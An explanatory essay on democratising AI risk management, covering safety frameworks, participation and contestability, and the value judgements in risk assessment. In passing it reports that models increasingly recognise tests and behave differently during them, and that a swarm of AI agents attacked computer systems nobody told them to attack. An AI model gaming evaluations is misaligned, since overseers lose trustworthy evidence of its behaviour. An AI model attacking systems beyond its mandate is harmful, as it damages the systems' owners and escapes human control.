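# Democratising AI risk management: participation and contestability from a sociotechnical perspective

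## AI risk management, and what it means to democratise it

AI risk management means finding the harms an AI system could cause, judging how likely and serious they are, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and acting on that decision. The companies that build and run AI systems do most of this work, and outsiders see only part of it. Democratising it means giving people outside those companies a share in the decisions and a way to challenge them. Supporters argue for this because risk assessments contain value judgements that technical skill cannot settle, and because AI systems do good or harm only as parts of larger social arrangements.

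### The steps of risk management

Standards for risk management use different words for much the same cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, sorts the methods into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. It lists risk tolerance, the most risk a decision-maker will accept, as one tool within analysis. Treating risk tolerance as a separate step is clearer, because measuring a risk is different from agreeing to run it.

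A large employer might use software to score job applications so that recruiters read only those with high scores. Risk identification means listing what could go wrong. The software might leak personal data or turn away good candidates. It might also have learned from past hiring records that people with career gaps rarely got the job, and so mark down anyone who took three years off to care for a parent. Somebody has to think of that possibility before anyone can test for it, and a carers' charity may well think of it sooner than an engineer.

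Analysis quantifies the listed risks. Suppose 2,000 qualified people apply, 400 of them with a career gap. In a trial, the software wrongly rejects 56 of those 400, or 14%, and 112 of the other 1,600, or 7%. The overall error rate of 8.4% does not show that qualified applicants with a career gap are wrongly rejected twice as often as the others.

The employer cannot decide whether to use the software from those figures alone. It also needs a tolerance, ideally one that specifies both a probability and a severity of harm. It might decide that no more than one in ten qualified applicants from any group may lose an interview through error, or that the error rate must be the same for everyone. This choice has consequences for the applicants, who neither bought the software nor use it. "Affected people" are those who, like these applicants, bear the consequences of an AI system whether or not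 they use it. "Stakeholders" is a broader term for anyone with an interest in the decision, including the recruiters, the vendor and the government.

Treatment, which Bengio and colleagues call mitigation, is what the employer does to reduce the risk. Suppose a recruiter now reads every rejected application that shows a career gap, and wrongful rejections in that group fall from 56 to 36, a rate of 9%. The remaining risk, called the residual risk, passes the one-in-ten rule but fails the equal-rates rule. Whether the software is acceptable therefore depends on which tolerance is applied, even though the safeguard and test results are the same.

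Governance connects the steps of the cycle by establishing who is responsible for each one, who keeps the records, who hears complaints and who has the authority to switch the software off.

### How frontier developers carry out these steps

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Unlike an employer, who knows what its hiring software is for, the developer of a frontier model cannot list in advance everything users will do with it. Developers have therefore focused their risk management on a short list of severe harms and the abilities a model would need to cause them. They set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed,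 according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Risk identification is narrower in these frameworks than it was for the employer. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Bengio and colleagues note that only a minority cover matters such as unlawful discrimination at scale. The harm to applicants with career gaps, however large, would fall outside most frameworks.

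The central device is the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues call these promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which requires the company to apply stronger safeguards.

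Developers run model evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Others use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to look for weaknesses. But test conditions differ from real use, and failing to find a weakness does not prove that there is none. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

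Risk tolerance is harder to find in these documents. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but doesn't specify how likely or severe a harm the company will accept. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to real-world effects, so the level of acceptable risk is often implicit. A reader has to infer it from what the company does when a model crosses the threshold, such as delaying a release or restricting access.

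AI developers mostly govern risk internally. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans go ahead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose. Other companies divide authority differently, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for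 validating any developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### Why the setting matters

Thresholds and evaluations are ways of judging the model. From a sociotechnical perspective, however, a technology and the people, rules and institutions around it shape each other, so nobody can judge the risks from the technology alone.

The danger of an AI tool for drug discovery depends on who can use it, who supervises them and how hard it is to buy the chemicals needed to make a toxin. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can easily repurpose such a tool to find new toxins for chemical weapons. Inside a pharmaceutical company, where a few vetted researchers use it under controlled access, it can produce medicines that anyone in need may receive. On an open website, it would offer most visitors very little, since few people design drugs, but it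 would give a serious capability to anyone who wanted to poison others. An evaluation of the model alone would return the same score in both settings, because the model is identical.

Settings also change, sometimes against the developer's wishes. When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, it gave the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only to approved researchers. Seger and colleagues recount that the weights were circulating publicly within about a week. This is a reason to keep testing what the most harmful users could do with models. The sociotechnical view complements that testing with questions that a laboratory cannot answer. In the hiring case, for example, recruiters and applicants are best placed to know whether recruiters under time pressure still overrule a low score, and whether rejected applicants ever learn that software was involved.

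### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The phrase "democratising AI" is older than this debate, and companies have mostly used it for something else. Seger and colleagues separate four meanings.

Democratising use means making AI tools cheap and easy enough for anyone to use, as Microsoft promised when it spoke of making AI accessible to all. Democratising development means letting more people build and modify the models. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers worked over a year to create BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means distributing the money from AI more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies that signed would have to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a substantial share of world economic output, such as 1%. Democratising governance means sharing influence over decisions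 about AI, including whether a given tool should be widely available at all.

These aims can conflict. If the public, properly consulted, preferred to keep the drug-discovery tool in licensed hands, democratic governance would require restricting its use. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider use, development and profit-sharing derive their value from the interests and values of the people they affect, and are not good in themselves. They prefer to call the wider spread of AI tools "broad accessibility" and reserve democratic language for governance. Democratising risk management is a form of democratising governance because it concerns shared control over decisions about risk, and it is compatible with very tight limits on who may use a model.

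Even within governance, "democratic" has different meanings. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "democratic governance" for transparency rules on developers and for stronger public institutions that test models before release. Elected governments would write and run those rules, which is democratic in an ordinary sense, but the people a model affects would take part only as voters. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) want more direct public involvement, especially in decisions with society-wide effects. They treat democracy as a matter of degree and propose levels that an organisation can use to measure how far it has handed decisions to a democratic process.

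Seger and colleagues hope such processes will produce legitimacy, which gives people bound by a decision reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. For example, an applicant who loses an interview under the one-in-ten rule will not like the rule any better for having been consulted, but may have less reason to call it arbitrary.

### Participation and contestability

Outsiders can share control over a risk decision before or after it is made. Participation means taking part beforehand, with anything from a right to be heard to a binding vote, as when the employer invites carers and disabled jobseekers to help set the tolerable error rate. Contestability is a property of the decision system, which must let outsiders challenge a decision and oblige the decision-maker to respond. The employer's system is contestable if a rejected applicant can demand the reasons, dispute them and get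 an answer from someone who can reverse the outcome.

Participation and contestability cannot replace each other. The people who take part in a consultation are usually a small and often self-selected group, which Seger and colleagues regard as a weak basis for legitimacy. One remedy is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly can still be wrong, or meet before the decisive evidence arrives, so people also need a way to reopen the matter. Contestability alone lets people object to a choice only after others have framed the options, and it works only for those who know that a decision has affected them. An applicant may guess that software turned her down, but someone at risk from a cyberattack that a model made easier has almost no chance of tracing the harm back to the decision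 to release the model.

Contestability differs from criticism because it includes an obligation to respond. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review some Risk Reports and lets them publish their disagreements, which makes the process more open than a purely internal one. However, the review procedure does not commit Anthropic to answer those disagreements or to reconsider. The reviewers must also be specialists in dangerous capabilities, who can check the reasoning in a report but have no mandate to speak for the people who would live with the risk.

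### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

During 2026, people inside the AI industry began to say publicly that companies could not manage the risks alone. In July, employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

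In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement worldwide. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. Amodei also wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology. His three steps, as he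 lists them, give work to evaluators, companies and governments, and he presents public deliberation as something the extra time would make possible.

The US administration rejected a slowdown, with President Trump citing the race against China. Most Americans seem to disagree. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some of that spread probably comes from the wording. The 77% is from a Quinnipiac University poll that offered stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS News question that produced the 55% had no such condition. Polls also fall short of participation, because respondents answer someone else's question without hearing evidence, and no company has to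 act on the result.

AI companies still write most of the safety thresholds. Sixteen developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and laws in the European Union and California have started to require them, but each developer still largely decides what its framework contains. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can defend how quickly it releases models while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its rivals.

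AI companies make cautious decisions in the same way as bold ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Many people who want AI to slow down will have welcomed the pause, but they had no part in the decision, and a voluntary policy gives them no say in when it ends.

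## Value judgements inside a risk assessment

The need for technical expertise justifies a company in keeping its risk decisions to itself only if risk assessment consists entirely of calculation. The company could argue that estimating the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon takes biologists, security engineers and statisticians, and that outsiders' opinions will not improve their calculations. But writers on chemicals and nuclear power have disputed for decades that risk assessment is only calculation. Lynn (1986) described critics of risk analysis who believed that people often missed its value-laden assumptions because of the "false precision" of the numbers. The easiest way to check their claim is to follow an assessor's choices in order.

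### Which harms count, and whose

Before measuring anything, the assessor has to decide what to look for. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to store radioactive waste, official studies estimated the effects on health. Many Nevadans thought it unfair that a state with no nuclear power plants should take the nation's waste, and some parties wanted to know how the site would affect the local economy. More accurate radiation estimates would not have addressed either concern. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies report on how public agencies assess hazards, notes that the official studies covered neither.

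A definition of risk can narrow the search in the same way. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, warn that a focus on harm can miss wrongs. A reckless driver who hurts nobody has arguably still wronged the other people on the road. Similarly, if the hiring software rejects an applicant for her career gap, but she would have failed the interview anyway, a count of lost jobs would leave her out. Including her in the assessment depends on whether people have a claim to fair treatment regardless of the outcome, which testing the software cannot settle.

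Someone also has to decide whose harm to count. Douglas and colleagues ask who makes the decision about a risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. With a self-driving taxi, the company decides how cautiously the car drives. Passengers benefit from the ride, but they share the risk with cyclists and pedestrians, who may not benefit. If the company reports only injuries to passengers, the assessment leaves out cyclists and pedestrians, even though they had less choice about being exposed to the risk than the passengers, who could have taken the bus.

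People who agree to measure risk by deaths, and agree on whose deaths to count, still have to choose what to divide the total by. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) gives the example of American coal mines, where accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply between 1950 and 1970 while accidental deaths per miner rose slightly. Both figures are correct, so whether mining became safer depends on whether one takes the view of a country that needs coal or of a miner.

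### How to compare harms

Suppose an authority must choose between two options. Option A has a 1-in-10 chance of killing 100 people. Option B has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of killing 8 million. Everyone accepts these numbers.

The usual method is to multiply probability by deaths. Option A then has 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected deaths and option B has 0.000001 × 8,000,000 = 8, so B is safer. But many people think that one disaster on that scale is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. An analyst can express this view by raising the number of deaths to a power greater than one before multiplying. With a power of 1.2, 100 deaths count as about 251 and A scores about 25. The 8 million deaths count as about 192 million and B scores about 192, which makes A much safer. A very slight extra aversion to large disasters is enough to flip the ranking, since it changes once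 the power passes about 1.02.

| Basis of comparison | Option A | Option B | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 8 | B |
| Deaths to the power 1.2, times probability | about 25 | about 192 | A |
| Chance that anybody dies | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | B |
| Deaths if the worst happens | 100 | 8 million | A |

There are two good reasons to use expected deaths. The method gives every life the same weight, and an authority that uses it for many similar decisions will probably have the fewest deaths overall. The second reason is weaker for a one-in-a-million catastrophe, which will not happen often enough for the results to average out.

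Some of the aversion to B may also rest on facts that the count left out. If losing 8 million people would wreck hospitals and food supplies, which would kill another 2 million, B's expected deaths rise to 10, equal to A's, without any special weighting. An assessor should complete the count before applying an exponent. Someone may still believe that a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths, and epidemiology cannot show whether that person is right.

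The totals also don't show how the risk is shared. If A's 100 victims would come from a village of 1,000, each villager has a 1-in-100 chance of dying. If B's victims would come from a country of 80 million, each citizen's chance is 1 in 10 million. Someone who objects to placing a heavy risk on a few people therefore has a reason to prefer B, and no row in the table reflects it.

### How much evidence, and which mistake is worse

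The example took the probabilities as given. In practice, nobody could tell a 1-in-1,000,000 chance from a 1-in-800,000 chance, and that difference alone would raise B's expected deaths to 10. So assessors must decide how much evidence is enough.

Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If the true success rate were 1 in 100, they would still see 300 straight failures about 5% of the time. A developer satisfied with 95% confidence can therefore conclude that the rate is below 1%, while one that wants 99% confidence needs about 460 straight failures. The developer can use statistics to calculate how much testing each level of confidence requires, but the right level depends on what happens if the conclusion is wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953, observing that a manufacturer should want stronger evidence that a drug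 contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Screening software can miss a case or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose it screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. On a sensitive setting it misses 5 of them and raises 800 false alarms. On a stricter setting it misses 15 and raises 200. The sensitive setting finds ten more sick people but raises 600 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a case is more than 60 times as bad as frightening a healthy person.

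Developers make such choices in their ordinary work. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) held about five hours of open-ended discussions with three staff of a medical-device company, a cyber-security expert who works on cars, and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical-device regulator. ("Epistopics" are, roughly, the things people learn about by doing their jobs.) The company's data scientist thought that missing a slowly developing disease might matter less than one would expect, because the patient will come back and a later test may find it, whereas a false alarm worries the patient and uses up a referral. This view is sensible, but it weighs one patient's delayed diagnosis against the worry and expense of others.

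The data scientist also said that when a device is too new to compare with anything, the manufacturer has to come up with its own way of deciding what accuracy is acceptable. According to the company's research director, one way to persuade the regulator is to gather well-known experts to name the minimum accuracy for a viable system. These experts know what the technology can achieve and how an error affects a patient, but they can't work out from that knowledge how many patients it is acceptable to subject to errors.

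Other problems in the study had nothing to do with values. The cyber-security expert had met safety engineers who believed there was no machine learning on a vehicle, even though 18 to 23 sensors in the braking system they were signing off used it. They needed better information, which a public consultation would not have supplied.

Crabtree and colleagues spoke to five research partners who were willing to talk, and they argue that insight matters more than sample size in this kind of work. Five people are enough to show that professionals make these judgements, but not to show how often. Since all five were professionals, the study offers no evidence that patients or drivers would judge better.

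### Fiorino's three reasons for participation

In *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, Fiorino (1989), a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued that it is not irrational for people to worry more about a hazardous-waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, even though radon is the greater danger. Non-experts also consider whether the decision was fair, whether they can control the source of the risk, and whether they can trust the institution that imposed it. He called their judgements "different, and arguably richer" than those of experts.

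Some survey evidence supports him. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* cites a study of five Massachusetts towns in which offers of compensation had almost no effect on residents' willingness to accept a waste facility. An offer to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections changed the most minds. People evidently cared about control, but inspections might also make a site safer, so the result does not completely separate the desire for control from concern about safety. Radon also remains the greater danger, and the estimate is not refuted by householders who oppose the waste site but never test their cellars.

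In a 1990 article, Fiorino gave three reasons for public participation that writers have used since. The normative reason is that leaving decisions to experts conflicts with democratic ideals, because people should have a share in decisions that put them at risk. The substantive reason is that lay people's judgements can be as sound as experts', and may draw on knowledge that experts lack. The instrumental reason is that participation makes a decision more legitimate and easier to carry out. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) describes how scholars turned these reasons into tests of whether a participation exercise had worked.

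A consultation that calms the neighbours while changing nothing succeeds instrumentally but fails normatively. Fiorino cites a review of American programmes from the 1960s and 1970s which found that agencies often used participation for their own ends without giving up any power. Organisers also cannot count on participation to calm people. In 1974 some 80,000 Swedes joined about 10,000 study circles on energy. The government expected that better understanding would reveal agreement on expanding nuclear power, but an official evaluation found that participants' attitudes barely differed from other people's and suggested that many had ended up more confused.

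The best-known case for the substantive reason is the sociologist of science Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in north-west England after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and had lived through earlier incidents at the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. As Schmid (2016) recounts, this knowledge let them make more relevant and accurate predictions than the scientists. The government at first expected its restrictions on selling sheep to last three weeks, but it did not lift the final ones until 2012.

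Wynne's example, however, is about facts. A more curious scientist could have asked the farmers where the sheep went and then redone the calculation. The example therefore gives experts a strong reason to listen, but a weaker reason to share power. It also applies to some AI risks more than others. Recruiters and applicants know things about hiring software that its developer does not, while very few members of the public have comparable knowledge about engineered viruses. For such risks, the case for participation has to rest mostly on the normative reason.

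### Joining analysis with deliberation

*Understanding Risk* turned these ideas into a procedure. The committee defined analysis as the use of rigorous, repeatable methods, judged by the standards of an expert community, to answer factual questions, and deliberation as any process in which people raise issues and consider them together. It wanted agencies to combine the two from the start, in what it called an "analytic-deliberative process". Affected people and officials help to frame the problem, analysts study it, and after the results are discussed, the analysts may need to study something else.

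A working group representing many interests changed the technical work at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State. The group discussed how people might use the land after the clean-up, and asked for different analyses of areas that might become farmland, because eating food grown in contaminated soil poses a different danger from walking across it. The analysts needed to know which future land use to model, and they could not determine that from toxicology.

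The National Academies committee acknowledged weaknesses in its proposal. It found little systematic knowledge about which forms of participation work, because agencies rarely reported their results. Broader deliberation can take longer and cost more, and people who profit from delay can demand more deliberation. A better account of a risk also does not guarantee a better decision. The committee therefore did not ask for full deliberation on every decision, and thought routine ones might need very little.

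### The argument applied to AI

In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang propose two changes to AI risk management. The first is to study the whole sociotechnical system, including the organisations and people around a model. The second is to start from harms, meaning damage that people actually suffer, and work back to the hazards that make them possible. Safety frameworks mostly start from a dangerous ability and work forward to the harm it might cause.

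Hurricane Katrina shows why the starting point of a risk assessment matters. After the New Orleans levees failed in 2005, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But depleted public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and stronger levees don't fix those problems. Similarly, a developer can make its model safer on every test while the harm continues from other causes.

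The paper's main example is image-based sexual abuse, in which people make or share sexual images of someone without consent, sometimes with AI. Developers can filter training data and block outputs, payment companies can help cut off sites that sell the images, and search engines can remove them from results. A 2025 US law requires platforms to take images down when a victim notifies them. Somebody still has to decide which images count as abusive. A detector may identify an image as synthetic, but whether it is abusive depends on consent. Mulligan and her co-authors therefore want victims to make the final decision on the standard for removal.

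They also borrow a test from the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who ask whether an organisation has the independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity for a given task. A model developer can filter millions of outputs, but it is not independent of its commercial interests and does not represent the people in the images.

The example suits the method unusually well because the harm is already common and its victims can describe it. A pandemic started with a model's help has no victims yet, so assessors have little choice but to reason from what models can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper accepts that model evaluations are necessary but objects to relying on them alone. It also recommends that organisations using AI assess their own uses. This makes sense for a hospital or an employer, but it would leave large gaps for a frontier model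 that millions of people use in ways nobody listed beforehand.

Orwat and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, find similar choices in the EU's AI Act. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but rights such as dignity, privacy and non-discrimination have no agreed unit of measurement. Someone must choose a definition of fairness, turn it into a metric and decide how to balance it against other values. The employer's one-in-ten and equal-rates rules rested on different definitions. Orwat and colleagues worry that the Act leaves many of these choices to companies and standards bodies, which lack the democratic legitimacy to make them.

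Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the most contentious version of the argument in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper on the study of existential risk. Researchers in that field often define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp object that "potential" implies a particular vision of the future, with advanced technology and vast numbers of people. Under some versions of the definition, a peaceful society that stayed at a modest level of technology forever would count as a catastrophe. They call the outlook behind this definition the "techno-utopian approach", and argue that a small and unrepresentative group holds it while giving advice that would affect everybody. They want a more diverse field and more democratic control over its policy recommendations.

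One reply is that nobody needs unusual values to fear extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in 2022 about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. This answers part of the criticism, but people with different values would still disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster that kills 99% of humanity. Someone who counts only the living would consider the two nearly equal, while someone who also counts everyone who might live later would consider extinction far worse. How much to spend on preventing extinction in particular therefore depends on contested values.

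An unrepresentative group can still be right about the probability of a pandemic, so the make-up of the field is not evidence against its estimates. Future people cannot vote, and if present voters care little about them, more democracy could leave them less protected. This is a serious problem for simple majority voting, but it does not give researchers a mandate to speak for future people.

### Can experts leave the values to policymakers?

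One answer is that experts should estimate probabilities and consequences, and policymakers should decide what to do about them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a version of this answer in a 1956 reply to Rudner, arguing that a scientist need not accept or reject a hypothesis and can instead report how probable it is. In 1983 the US National Research Council distinguished risk assessment, the scientific part, from risk management, the political part, and the Environmental Protection Agency built its approach on that distinction.

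Separating facts from values works well for some of these choices. An analyst can supply every figure in the table for options A and B without choosing a row. The makers of the screening software could publish the missed cases and false alarms at each setting and let a health authority decide whether a missed case is 60 times as bad as a false alarm. So the argument that values are inseparable from risk estimates is too strong. Assessors can leave out many of the weights, as long as they publish enough for others to redo the calculation.

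Policymakers cannot later adjust for choices made before the data were collected. If nobody recorded which applicants had career gaps, they cannot apply the equal-rates rule. Reweighting the health estimates for Yucca Mountain would not have revealed the effect on local businesses. Fiorino criticises the assumption that public values matter only for what is left over "after the experts have done their work", because the important questions often concern how experts design an analysis and what they assume.

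The many small decisions behind a probability are also a problem for Jeffrey's answer. An analyst has to drop doubtful data, pick a model and stop testing at some point. An analyst who reports a probability of 1% has already accepted that the evidence for that figure is good enough, as Rudner had foreseen. Public rules agreed in advance can settle some of these decisions, and the Environmental Protection Agency adopted guidelines for that purpose, but such rules work best for familiar hazards. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a survey of disputes over risk assessment, warns that worldviews and values influence scientists too, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Many estimates of frontier AI risk are made at those limits. This is a reason to seek a wider range of experts and publish their disagreements, though not to expect a better number from a random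 member of the public.

The division of labour also requires a policymaker outside the company, but most frontier developers estimate the risks of their own models and then decide for themselves whether to release them.

Expertise therefore gives nobody special authority to decide what to measure, whom to count or how sure to be. That does not show who should have this authority. Elected governments may have a better claim to it than any consultation, and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs more participation. Who should set the tolerance is a separate question. Facts such as the hiring software's error rates do not depend on anyone's opinion. But the argument does affect when outsiders need to be involved. The National Academies committee complained that agencies commonly asked for comments after most of the work was done. By then the assessors have already decided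 what to measure, though outsiders can still argue about the weights.

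## Which decisions about AI need democratic control

Even if expertise gives a company no special authority over values, the public does not automatically have a right to take part in its decisions. A family choosing a holiday also makes value judgements, but its neighbours have no right to a vote. *Democratizing AI*, an essay from New Global Politics, describes democracy as essentially a fair, free and equal way of making collective decisions on "issues of public concern". The case for democratic control therefore depends largely on which issues are of public concern. Even committed supporters of participation limit where it applies. Ovadya and colleagues prioritise decisions with society-wide effects, which suggests that democratic governance is less valuable for other decisions.

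### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The best-known argument for democratic control over only a narrow range of AI decisions comes from Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*. He opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. His title overstates his position. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) reject much of his argument but note that he favours deliberation about AI and denies only that more participation is always better.

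Himmelreich begins with legitimacy. People who live under an institution can ask why they should accept its power over them, and democratic procedures are one answer. But he thinks only three conditions raise this question. The first is coercion, as when a state makes people pay taxes. The second is pervasive impact, when an institution's decisions affect most parts of people's lives. The third is a scheme of social cooperation, in which people contribute and depend on others to do the same, as with public insurance. States meet all three conditions. A bakery meets none of them, so its customers have no claim to vote on the recipes, even if they care a lot about them.

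He argues that AI by itself meets none of the conditions. When a court uses software to help decide who stays in jail before trial, it is the court that coerces people, and it had that power before it bought the software. Any pervasive impact comes from the social structures around the system, and AI neither creates nor extends schemes of cooperation. If the court already answers to the public, a second democratic process for its software needs its own justification.

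Himmelreich also thinks democratic institutions should control coarse-grained decisions, which include standards of performance and norms of practice. Fine-grained decisions are the concrete choices of development and deployment, such as what data to train a model on, and he would leave these to experts, developers and entrepreneurs. For the hiring software, a parliament might set the law on discrimination and a limit on error rates, while the vendor chose the training records and the type of model. Developed countries already have laws and institutions for the coarse-grained decisions, so he considers much of the call to democratise AI redundant.

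The distinction matters to Himmelreich because participation takes money and time, and may lead to worse decisions. Suppose the vendor pays 30 job applicants £150 a day to spend three days on one question. That takes 90 person-days and £13,500, which is cheap for a limit on errors that will govern thousands of applications. Doing the same for each of 200 technical choices would take 18,000 person-days and £2.7 million. Even if a rich company could afford this, the participants would still have to find the time. Himmelreich observes that the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part effectively. A process meant to help them may therefore give more influence to people who already have plenty of it.

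He also objects that popular participation can be morally short-sighted, overlooking some problems and creating others. He thinks it is also the wrong remedy for the injustices that usually prompt calls for it, such as discriminatory software, because a majority may be content with a system that discriminates. He would prefer to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making, which cover the work of regulators and government departments.

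### Does AI meet the three conditions?

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, though differently from a tax authority. Medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody can live an ordinary life in a digital society without being subject to it. This is true, but electricity and banking are coercive by the same standard. States regulate both, so the comparison supports public control of the system as a whole, but it does not yet justify giving the public a role in designing individual parts, such as a substation or an AI model.

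The second condition is a bigger problem for Himmelreich's argument. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point to social media and search engines, which shape what millions of people read and how they interact. These services would not exist without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to attribute their impact to an institution that would have had it anyway. Wielinga and Buijsman also read Himmelreich as treating each condition as sufficient on its own. If that reading is right, one clear case of pervasive impact is enough to create a demand for legitimacy.

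They find coercion in government software, including systems that Dutch agencies have used to look for benefit fraud. A study of Dutch municipalities found that civil servants often developed such systems at their own discretion, without a policy decision by elected politicians. This is evidence against the idea that existing democratic institutions already control these decisions, but it fits Himmelreich's remedy fairly well, because the fault lay in the administration.

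On redundancy, Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that permits generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Supporting that law would not mean agreeing that employers may replace translators with any system that adds a watermark. Legislatures leave most matters to private choice, often deliberately, so a gap in the law does not always call for a new democratic process. But nobody can cite the law as evidence that the public consented to something it doesn't cover.

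Wielinga and Buijsman prefer to start from domination rather than Himmelreich's conditions. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated if others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". Applying this test to a private company doesn't require showing that the company resembles a state. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes a compatible view of automated decision systems, arguing that private power over people's jobs, finances and healthcare also needs legitimation, but that the right method depends on the type of power and the burdens each method imposes. For a rejected loan application, a right of appeal might be enough.

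Some evidence suggests that people value control even when they do not use it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as support for giving people a voice, but concede that participants may have discovered that the original division was hard to improve. A company might also exploit the finding by using a panel with very little influence to win acceptance for its decisions.

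To address the burden of participation, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and focusing on the governance of AI systems, with participation in design only where it helps governance. Design demands more work from participants and may mostly benefit the system's owner. Their position is close to Himmelreich's own division of labour, though they reject his reasons for it.

### When a technical choice changes a political one

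In a 2023 paper, Merel Noorman and Tsjalling Swierstra agree with Himmelreich that the larger system around an algorithm, rather than the algorithm itself, creates a demand for legitimacy. But they argue that technology helps to shape that system, so a choice left to technicians can alter the political decision they were supposed to carry out.

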